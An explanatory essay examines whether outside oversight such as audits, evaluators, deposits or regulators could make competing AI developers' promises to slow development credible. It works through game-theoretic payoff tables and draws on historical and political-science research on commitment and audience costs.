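# Can outside oversight make restraint credible among competing AI developers?

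## Why can AI developers not simply promise to hold back?

AI developers compete to build the most capable systems, and several of them say they would rather do it more slowly. Whether they can slow down depends largely on whether each can believe the others' promises. One proposed remedy for distrust is outside oversight, in which a body the developers do not control checks what they do and perhaps penalises them when they break their word.

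There are few competing developers. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His statement appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

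In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support (*From AI race to AI brakes*, Business Standard). The heads of four rival companies had thus agreed in public that the race was too fast, which raises the question of why they don't just promise each other to slow down, and then do it.

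A developer shows restraint by doing less than it could to get ahead. It can slow its capability research, the work that makes models more able. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next, and that the company says it has moved more than 100 people from capability teams to safety work. A developer can also delay a release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as later saying that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A developer can pause training, as OpenAI did with its most capable models in September. Or it can accept a minimum of safety work, such as a risk assessment before every new training run, and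 go only as fast as that work allows.

Most of these measures fall well short of stopping. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) by at least six weeks, but that smaller-scale research continued. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists the products released in early October, weeks after the four chiefs had agreed to slow down, and concludes that the releases did not look like a pause. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since the list includes a cheap small model and a new interface, and an outsider can learn little from either about the pace of research. But the list does show how hard it is to tell from a company's products whether it is holding back.

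### Promises, bluffs and the bodies that might check them

Here, a promise is a developer's statement that it will do something its rivals want. Amodei made one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that he thinks companies can build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A threat is a statement that the speaker will do something unwelcome if the other side misbehaves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, in which the threat is to restart development.

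A bluff is a promise or threat that its maker doesn't mean to carry out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race that includes bluffers. These players pledge to follow safety precautions and then ignore them in every round, to exploit the careful players who deal only with partners that have pledged.

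A rival would like to know a developer's intentions, meaning what it would choose if nothing bound it. Game theorists call this the developer's type. For example, a rival would want to know whether a company that pauses today would keep pausing once a competitor overtook it. Nobody outside the company can look this up, and its own leaders may not know.

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because carrying it out will be in the maker's interest when the time comes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this idea to ask how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They acknowledge that people may believe a pledge for other reasons, such as the maker's good reputation. The stricter test is the useful one here because it doesn't depend on the parties' good opinion of one another.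 The threat to restart development passes this test, as the payoffs below show.

An overseer is any body outside the developer that checks its conduct or can penalise it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, with the same access as an employee, to verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He gave the example of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer did what it said or what a rule requires, and it carries no penalty by itself. An audit of Anthropic's six-week delay would compare the start date first planned for training with the actual one. Tech Trenches complains that both dates currently rest on Anthropic's own documents.

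A licence is a permission that an activity legally requires and that an authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. Amodei's November proposals for a federal law come close to licensing. According to La Nación, they would let officials block the training or deployment of a model above a certain capability unless its safeguards were equally strong. UA.News reports that they would also let a regulator, meaning a public overseer with legal powers, ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. These are still proposals, and legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

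### A game with two developers

A small game illustrates the problem. Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer overall, including money, standing, and its own share of any danger. In each cell, the first number is for the developer choosing the row and the second is for its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
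|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (1 each). If the rival holds back, a developer earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it earns 1 by racing and loses 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and end up with 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each choose sensibly and both do worse as a result.

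Developers have two motives to race. One is temptation, the 4 against the 3. A developer that is certain its rival will hold back can still gain by getting ahead. Donald Trump expressed this temptation bluntly when reporters asked him about the risks of AI, answering, "whoever wins with AI wins," as quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

The other motive is fear (the 1 against the −1). A developer with no wish to dominate anyone may still refuse to be the only one that stops. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI says that its pause in September did real harm to its competitive position, and that without shared standards a developer that slows down cannot know whether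 the others are doing the same.

Good information about the rival would solve the problem if a developer races only out of fear. But it would not help with a developer that is tempted to get ahead, and might make matters worse, since the best time to race ahead is when you know the other side has stopped.

The game's payoffs also give developers reason to believe each other's threats but not each other's promises. "If you race, I will race" is credible because a developer whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly shows, with its own numbers, that a country that finds its partner racing does better to restart than to wait. "If you hold back, I will hold back" is not credible because a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

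The basic argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates its payoffs from components including the cost of development, the strategic prize and the chance of a catastrophe, which it sets at 10 per cent if neither country races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.5 to each country, racing alone 3.2 and a mutual race 1.0; the same arithmetic gives 0.6 to the country left behind. The order is the same as in the table above, even with a substantial risk of disaster included. However, the figures are illustrative, and the paper states that no evidence guides the size of the two main stakes. The figures show that a dilemma can persist despite a large shared danger, but not that the real race has this structure.

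### The promise comes before the temptation

Suppose that both developers sincerely promise in the autumn to hold back. In the spring, one of them finds that a single large training run would put it clearly ahead. The promise has not changed the numbers in the table, so racing is still worth 4 to that developer, against 3 for holding back. It may keep its promise anyway, as people do keep promises that go against their own interests. But its rival has to decide what to do before it finds out, and could foresee the temptation as easily as anyone.

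A sincere developer has two problems that sincerity cannot solve. The first is that a bluffer would make the same promise. Patell and Guest describe how an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break its promise. To rule this out, the penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed what even the most aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. The second problem is that the prize may grow after the promise is made, so a penalty that looked heavy at the time may look trivial later.

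The other problem is that intentions change. Patell and Guest note that the standard models of signalling assume a fixed type, whereas the people in charge are replaced and those who stay change their minds, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach. They are writing about governments, but the point also applies to companies, whose chief executives can leave. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, so it now has owners who took no part in its earlier promises. In the eleven months to August, it also signed agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion dollars, according to an estimate by The Information cited in *Who Can Say No?*, and many of those commitments run for years. They will make each further delay harder, but *Who Can Say No?* goes too far in concluding that such spending will prevent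 the companies from slowing down, since Anthropic did postpone a training run in November.

Outsiders also have reasons beyond game theory to discount the promise. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for", the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap in September. If talk of restraint helps to sell shares, a company will talk that way whatever it intends. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is sympathetic to much of what Amodei proposes, finds no explanation of why he would notice in time that safe development was impossible, and then stop. Amodei himself says, in a line that thezvi quotes, that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

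Businesses usually handle this problem with a contract, which a court can enforce by making a party that defaults pay. AI developers may not have that option, because an agreement among competitors to slow down resembles the collusion that competition law forbids. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to pace their development together. An informal agreement brings back the original problem because no court would enforce it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, but did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits.

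### Where this picture may be wrong

In the table, a developer would rather race alone than share in mutual restraint. A developer that takes the danger seriously might not. If it fears catastrophe enough to value racing alone at 2 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same, the temptation disappears, because it now prefers to hold back if its rival does. The fear remains, because it still prefers 1 to −1 if the rival races. Its best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the rival. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The example in *Agreements Have a Clock* is similar. Under its formula, raising the risk from a lone racer from 20 per cent to above 34 per cent removes the temptation, but the country still does better to race if the other one is racing.

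So a shared fear of catastrophe makes restraint possible but not certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something close to this for two profit-maximising firms. The leading firm can pause at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle while the other catches up, and this pattern can sustain itself. But so can a race between the two, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

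In Han and colleagues' model, whether developers need outside enforcement depends on the size of the risk. A careless developer works faster than a careful one but may lose everything in a disaster. If it works one and a half times as fast, their formulas give three zones. Below a 33 per cent chance of disaster, racing is better for everyone, so no restraint is needed. Above about 78 per cent, developers come to choose safety without any enforcement. Each developer's interest conflicts with the common interest only between these two thresholds. The upper threshold may be too low for AI, however, because in this model a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If one company's catastrophe would ruin its rivals too, as the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, a developer cannot save itself by being careful, so it has less reason to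 hold back alone.

Amodei's objection, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is different. In his account, job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. In the terms of the table, this adds a reward for restraint, which would reduce the temptation. The argument seems plausible for practices that are easy to copy. It is less convincing for limits on speed itself, because Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

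The last doubt is about the assumption that developers face each other for only one round. Real developers meet repeatedly, and one that cheats today can expect its rivals to stop cooperating tomorrow. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Cheating then gains a developer 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses it 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Even without an overseer, cheating brings no expected net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one in three, which is a low threshold.

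The calculation assumes that each developer will notice when the other cheats and that there will be another round worth playing. Patell and Guest observe that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings. This presupposes that the others will still be able to do so later, and a decisive lead could take that ability away. The chance of another round also has to be higher when the payoff from racing ahead alone is larger. If that payoff were 21 instead of 4, a purely self-interested developer would keep its word only if the chance were at least nine in ten.

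## How does an accountable body make a promise or threat costly to fake?

Repeated dealings keep two developers honest only while neither can win so much in one round that it stops caring about the next. An outside body adds another safeguard because it can penalize a developer that breaks its word. The threat of a penalty makes a promise riskier for a developer that is bluffing than for one that means to keep its word and so doesn't expect to be penalized. Economists and political scientists developed this idea in studies of nuclear threats, business contracts and royal debt long before anyone applied it to AI.

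### Giving someone else the power to hurt you

After 1945 the United States promised to defend allies around the world, but it was far from obvious that it would go to war for them. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states can make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands, as Reiter explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025).

Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) treats much of the later theory of threats as an elaboration of this tactic.

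An AI developer can't commit itself irreversibly, as a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing away the steering wheel. It could delete a model or sell its chips, but it could also train another model and buy more chips. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) has an example that fits its position better, which is that a corporation's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. Lenders and business partners can believe a company's promises because they can sue if it breaks them. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. AI developers may be unable to make enforceable promises to each other to slow down, since competition law may forbid the contract.

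In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson called this giving a hostage. A hostage is anything valuable that one party puts at risk as security for its own good behaviour, such as a deposit. It should be worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, who might otherwise look for an excuse to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and does better to send the plainer one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, a developer could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke a promise to delay training, but the money shouldn't go into the budget of the body that judges the case.

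*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader ties his hands by creating a cost he will bear only if he fails to follow through. He sinks costs by incurring them in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Anthropic sank a cost when it held back its Mythos model for about four months. But a company that was bluffing could have waited just as long, and a past delay has no bearing on the next decision. In the two-developer game, subtracting the same amount from all of a developer's payoffs leaves racing as attractive relative to restraint as before. A deposit or a fine does change the decision, because a developer loses the money only if it races.

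Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars now usually see commitment and signalling as alternative ways for an institution to influence states. But one overseer could offer both. A developer that opens its offices to inspectors takes on a burden whether or not it behaves well, and also becomes easier to punish.

### A king who could not be trusted with a loan

The standard historical case is the seventeenth-century English Crown. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses it to show how a ruler who could break any promise came to make believable ones. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. James also broke a promise of restraint. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised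 to sell only a fixed number. He soon sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

North and Weingast explain why the Crown's need to borrow again was not enough to ensure that it repaid its loans. A king fighting to keep his throne cares little about future loans, since he may not survive to need them, so he is most likely to default in wartime, when he has borrowed most heavily. A developer that sees a decisive lead within reach is in a similar position, because it may not expect to need its rivals' trust again.

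In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and changed the terms on which they held the throne. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to alter a loan or raise a new tax, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also gained, for the first time, the right to audit government spending. It represented the owners of wealth, who had good reason to object to a default. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government, which reduced the king's temptation to default while the other changes made default harder.

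Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national income to around 40 per cent. Over the same decade, the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the 1690s, and it reached 3 per cent in the 1730s. Borrowing far more would normally mean paying a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much less risky.

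Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, dispute this. They find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. Some of North and Weingast's own figures fit this conclusion. The government paid 14 per cent in 1693, well within the 6 to 30 per cent the Crown had paid before the Revolution, although the earlier loans were small and short-term.

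The two findings are compatible, because the amount that people would lend jumped within a decade while the interest rate took much longer to fall. War and new taxes explain some of the jump, so it doesn't reflect trust alone. But the episode suggests that lenders may deal with a newly constrained borrower well before they fully trust it. Rivals might likewise doubt an AI developer's restraint for years after a sound overseer is in place, which is a serious drawback when the leading companies are only months apart.

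### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose that an overseer penalises racing. The expected penalty, X, is the chance that the overseer detects and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size of the punishment. A developer that races loses X whether or not its rival races too, and a developer that holds back loses nothing extra. The game from the previous section then looks like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
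|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 − X |
| **Developer races** | 4 − X, −1 | 1 − X, 1 − X |

If the rival holds back, a developer earns 3 by holding back and 4 − X by racing, so it should hold back once X is above 1. If the rival races, the developer earns −1 by holding back and 1 − X by racing, so it should hold back once X is above 2.

If the penalty is below 1, each developer still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and the penalty leaves them poorer without changing their behavior.

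When the penalty X for racing is between 1 and 2, a developer no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival, but it still does worse by holding back if its rival races. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by departing from it alone. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on trust. Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back earns 3p − (1 − p) on average, which is 4p − 1. Racing earns (4 − X)p + (1 − X)(1 − p), which is 3p + 1 − X. Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2 − X, so a developer needs to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back if the penalty is 1.1, but only 10 per cent sure if it is 1.9.

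Above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival intends. Even a developer that is quite certain its rival is a cynic can expect the rival to hold back, if the cynic's payoffs are the ones in the table.

Overseers miss some violations, so the fine has to be much larger than X. If a developer that races has a 25 per cent chance of being detected and punished, the fine must exceed 4 for joint restraint to be an equilibrium, and 8 for restraint to be a developer's better choice whatever its rival does. The gain from cheating on a restrained rival is only 1. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would halve both fines.

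The payoffs in this illustration are invented. It assumes that both developers know the penalty and face the same one, and that they respond to averages, so a small chance of a large fine deters them as well as a certain small one. It also assumes that they can pay, which may not be true of a company that owes several times what it is worth. Finally, it assumes that the overseer never punishes a developer that held back. If the overseer wrongly punished 5 per cent of those developers, racing would raise the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, and the fines would have to exceed 5 and 10 instead of 4 and 8.

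The result depends most on the assumed payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 21 instead of 4, removing the temptation to race would take an expected penalty above 18, which requires a fine above 72 when the chance of detection is 25 per cent. With an expected penalty of only 10, each developer would race if it expected its rival to hold back, and hold back if it expected its rival to race. The stable outcomes would then have one developer racing alone while the other held back, so a fine that looked heavy would protect the racer from competition.

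Small penalties can still help sustain restraint among developers that expect to meet again. North and Weingast argue that institutions complement reputation, and the repeated version of the game supports this. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to deter cheating in a single round. Over many rounds, it reduces the immediate gain from cheating from 1 to 0.5 and raises the loss in each later round from 2 to 2.5. Restraint can then last if the chance of another round is at least one in six, instead of one in three. But with a prize of 21, the same penalty lowers the required chance only from 90 to 87.5 per cent.

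### "I stop only if you stop"

A developer that says "I stop only if you stop" promises to stop if its rival does and threatens to race otherwise. Without an overseer, the rival should believe the threat but doubt the promise. When the penalty is between 1 and 2, the rival can believe both, because the developer does better by matching whatever the rival does.

If the penalty is above 2, the developer's threat to race is no longer credible, because it would hold back even if its rival raced. This does no harm if the rival faces the same penalty. But if the rival is outside the overseer's reach, as a Chinese company might be for an American regulator, the rival races and earns 4, while the supervised developer gets −1.

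The overseer could avoid this by punishing a developer only if it races while its rival holds back, which would leave the supervised developer free to race if its rival does. If the rule covers both developers, joint restraint is an equilibrium once X is above 1, as before. But no penalty, however large, can remove the fear entirely. A developer should now hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 2/(1 + X), which is 80 per cent at a penalty of 1.5 and still 50 per cent at a penalty of 3. The overseer also has to know what both developers are doing before it can punish either.

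Developers also have to believe the overseer's own threat to punish a breach. Schelling observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. As long as developers believe the overseer, it never has to fine anyone. If one of them commits a breach anyway, the overseer may have to punish the country's leading AI company, at some harm to the country. Parliament's threat to remove a bad king was believable partly because Charles I and James II had already been removed. The Revolution Settlement also specified what conduct would lead to removal. A new AI regulator could set similarly clear conditions but would have no precedents, and whether it would carry out a punishment is a separate problem.

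### Why not let the company's own board do it?

A developer could try to bind itself by writing a promise into its charter, making its board responsible for enforcing it, or giving a non-profit body control of the company. These arrangements make the promise harder to break, because someone has to vote to break it and perhaps defend that decision in public.

Those who would gain from breaking a promise can often change the arrangement meant to enforce it. A board can amend a charter, and even if the charter forbids this, a court may allow it when the shareholders agree. The directors of a controlling non-profit can decide that racing serves its mission. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

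More drastic devices also have problems. A company's rules could require it to destroy its models if it ever took the lead, but its creditors would have good reason to go to court, and its government might well intervene. Or the company could give a well-known critic of racing a large block of shares that carried votes only if the company raced. The critic would then have a large financial stake in the company's success and might come to favor racing.

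English judges before 1688 were in much the same position as a company's board. The king could dismiss them at will, and the Stuart kings dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616–17 and Chief Justice Crew in 1627 for ruling against the Crown. In time this produced judges who mostly supported the king. After the Revolution, a judge could lose office only through a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament. North and Weingast say that Parliament's motives were no better than the Crown's. But lenders were safer because a default now needed the agreement of people whom the king could not replace and who stood to lose by it.

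An evaluator that a company invites in falls between a board and a regulator. It is independent in that it has its own staff and reputation. But a company that can withdraw the invitation has some of the power that the Stuart kings had over their judges, whom they could dismiss. The evaluator's position would be stronger if a law required the company to admit it, or if ending the arrangement triggered a penalty that the company could not waive.

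### Do people punish broken promises?

Much of the research on credible threats concerns audience costs, the penalties a leader suffers from the people he answers to rather than from a court or regulator. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which either leader can, at any point, start a war, give way or raise the stakes. The leader who gives way suffers an audience cost, which is larger the longer the dispute has run in public. A leader who keeps escalating therefore shows the other side that he probably means to fight. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz, 1999) explains that Fearon expected democracies to make more believable threats because elections give voters an easy way to punish a leader.

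If this works for companies, a developer's public pledge might be believable without any regulator, because its rivals would know that customers, employees and investors would desert a company that broke its word. It is unclear whether these people would actually leave.

Schultz raises the same doubt about voters. Bluffing can be good strategy, so it is not obvious why voters should punish a leader for it. Fearon assumes that voters care about national honour. In a model by Alastair Smith, they take a broken commitment as a sign of incompetence. Schultz doubts that this is the whole answer, since it is unclear why voters should think less of a leader who threatened and backed down than of one who never made a threat.

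Michael Tomz tested the premise in survey experiments published in 2007. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the American president either stayed out or threatened to use force and then did nothing. They disapproved more of the president who made an empty threat, and their disapproval grew the further he had escalated before backing down. This is good evidence that people dislike the inconsistency itself, but weaker evidence on whether the dislike survives in a real crisis, where people also care who wins.

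Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give several reasons, most of which apply well to AI companies. One is that leaders avoid clear commitments. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat truly committed a leader who was not already committed. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is similarly open-ended. It includes no date, measurement or test, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

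Snyder and Borghard also find that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's deeds match his words. They find no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Customers who like a new model may likewise forgive a company for breaking a promise to delay it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it. Shareholders are in the same position when their company gains by breaking a promise to a competitor.

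Another finding is that authoritarian governments facing a democracy's threats don't understand audience costs as the theory requires. A penalty can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it would be imposed. A developer in Beijing might well doubt that American customers, or even an American regulator, would punish an American company for getting ahead.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged earlier statistical studies that had found democracies' threats succeed more often. They objected that many of the disputes in those studies' data contained no real threat. When they used data on explicit threats, the democratic advantage disappeared.

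Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that a leader who expects punishment for a bluff will not bluff, so the theory predicts few punished bluffers. To address this, Snyder and Borghard look for signs that leaders anticipated the punishment. That is a better test than counting punished leaders, but it could still miss a leader who never made a threat because he feared having to back down.

Other studies suggest that audience costs exist under particular conditions. Tomz compared backing down with staying out, but a leader who has already made a threat can no longer stay out. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) therefore compared backing down with all the other options, including war, and found that audience costs can be very large relative to the approval a leader loses by fighting. For a developer, the equivalent comparison is between breaking a pledge and losing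 a lead, and most investors would probably be angrier about the lost lead.

Potter and Baum examined 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn of a leader's blunders only where there are both effective, widespread media and a robust opposition. If either is missing, leaders can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) similarly finds that the size of this punishment, called an audience cost, depends on a free press and on the rules for appointing and removing leaders. It also estimates that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, partly by discouraging opponents from starting disputes.

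An auditor could make sure that people hear when a developer breaks a promise, as the press does when a leader fails to carry out a threat. Those people would still have to care about the breach and have some way to act on it. Even then, the gains from breaking a promise to slow down may outweigh their disapproval, as Patell and Guest warn in the case of states. To convince its rivals, a developer would do better to promise not to start a training run before a specific date, and to put down a deposit that it forfeits if an outside auditor finds that it started early.

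## Does an overseer constrain developers, or reveal what they intend?

A deposit that a developer forfeits if it breaks its promise could reassure a rival in two ways. The rival might conclude that the developer now has too much to lose by starting its training run early, even if its leaders want to. Or it might conclude that the leaders never intended to start early, because a company that planned to cheat probably wouldn't have put down the deposit and let an auditor in.

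In the constraint account, institutions change behaviour by altering the incentives that decision-makers face. In the information account, they do so by letting others learn what a decision-maker will really do. Which account is right affects what kind of overseer to build. An overseer that works by constraint needs the power to impose heavy penalties and could keep most of what it learns confidential. One that works by providing information needs deep access to developers and a way of reporting that their rivals trust, but it might not need any power to punish.

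Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce, and the best-known attempt to distinguish between the two explanations is about war. In 1999 Schultz asked whether democracies behave differently in a crisis because their leaders have more to lose from war or because other states can more easily tell what they intend.

### Two explanations, one set of institutions

Both explanations start from the observation that democracies seem not to go to war with each other. The constraint account goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that rulers start wars lightly when they suffer none of the harm. An elected leader can lose office over a failed war, and in a democracy more people can veto the decision to start one.

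On the information account, wars often start because one side misjudges how willing the other is to fight, and democracies are harder to misjudge. Fearon's audience costs are one reason, because a leader who expects punishment for backing down is less able to bluff. In earlier work, Schultz proposed that opposition parties also reveal a government's resolve. If they support its threat, foreigners can infer that the threat is serious, and if they object, foreigners learn that it lacks support at home. A free press has a similar effect.

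The same elections could both constrain a government and reveal what it intends, so finding that democracies fight fewer wars would show that their institutions matter, but not why. Comparing countries that have a free press with countries that have elections doesn't help much, because they are mostly the same countries. Schultz cites one comparison in which measures of press freedom and of elections agreed in 86 per cent of cases. He therefore looked for an outcome on which the two explanations lead to opposite predictions.

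### Threaten, resist, stand firm

Schultz's model has two states, a challenger and a target. The target owns a disputed good, such as territory, that is worth 1. The challenger can leave things as they are or threaten to take the good by force. If it makes a threat, the target can concede or resist. If the target resists, the challenger can back down or go to war. Both states have a negative payoff from war, and each knows only its own. If the challenger backs down, the target keeps the good and the challenger incurs an audience cost.

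At the last move, a challenger stands firm only if war would be less bad for it than the audience cost. Its threat is genuine if it would stand firm and a bluff otherwise. The target would like to concede to genuine threats and resist bluffs, but it can't tell them apart.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that each state's payoff from war is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 0, and that the challenger's payoff from backing down is −0.75. Three-quarters of challengers would then stand firm. The other quarter also make threats, since the target concedes often enough to make bluffing worthwhile. A target that resists has a 25 per cent chance of keeping the good and a 75 per cent chance of war, so it should resist only if its own payoff from war is above −1/3, which is true of a third of targets.

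Suppose the challenger becomes a democracy. On the constraint account, its payoff from war falls by, say, 0.1. On the information account, either its payoff from backing down falls by the same amount, or the target can see the challenger's payoff from war.

| | Threats that are genuine | Targets that resist | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| **War costs the challenger more** | 65% | 54% | 35% |
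| **Backing down costs the challenger more** | 85% | 18% | 15% |
| **Target sees the challenger's payoff** | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Making war more costly raises the chance of war because targets take threats less seriously and resist more often, while most challengers still mean what they threaten. A much larger cost would lower the chance, because no challenger would be willing to fight and so none would make threats. Higher audience costs can also raise or lower the chance of war, depending on their initial level. We therefore can't distinguish the two accounts by counting wars.

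Counting threats doesn't separate the two accounts either. In Schultz's model, threats become rarer when the cost of war rises or when the target can see the challenger's payoff, but more common when audience costs rise. Only the target's response separates the accounts cleanly. Targets should resist democratic threats more often if democracy mainly constrains leaders, and less often if it mainly provides information.

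### What the disputes showed

Schultz tested this on 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted the target as resisting if it responded with military action. He controlled for the two states' relative power, whether they were neighbours or allies, and what the challenger wanted.

Targets were almost 25 per cent less likely to respond with force when the challenger was a democracy, an absolute difference of eight or nine percentage points. In a typical dispute between two minor powers, for example, the estimated chance of a military response was 43 per cent if the challenger was not a democracy and 34 per cent if it was. Facing a major power instead of a minor one made about the same difference. The information account predicts an effect in this direction.

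But these estimates leave out disputes during the two world wars. With those disputes included, the estimated effect is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Schultz separated them after a preliminary look at the data showed that targets responded with force 41 per cent of the time during the world wars and 62 per cent otherwise. He checked whether the difference arose because many of the states were already fighting someone else, and found that it did not.

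Dropping cases after seeing the data is a reason for caution. But Schultz's result doesn't depend on one unusual era, because the effect is significant both before 1914 and during the Cold War when he tests each period separately. Most likely, the pattern is real in ordinary times and fades in a general war, for reasons no one has explained. That makes it harder to apply to AI, since an all-out race may have more in common with a general war than with an ordinary dispute.

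The same pattern might also arise if democracies tend to threaten states that would have given in anyway. A leader who fears losing office over a war has good reason to choose easy targets, and those targets could give in without learning anything about the leader's intentions. Schultz checked for this by comparing each target's responses only with its own responses in other disputes. The estimated effect shrank by 30 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. This makes the explanation less likely, but the check would miss a democracy that threatened a normally stubborn state when that state was weak. Schultz says he can't rule out selection.

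He also acknowledges that both accounts could be true. Democracy might make war more damaging for leaders and also make their threats more believable. The result would then show only that the second effect was stronger. It is evidence that information matters in these crises, but it does not show how much constraint matters.

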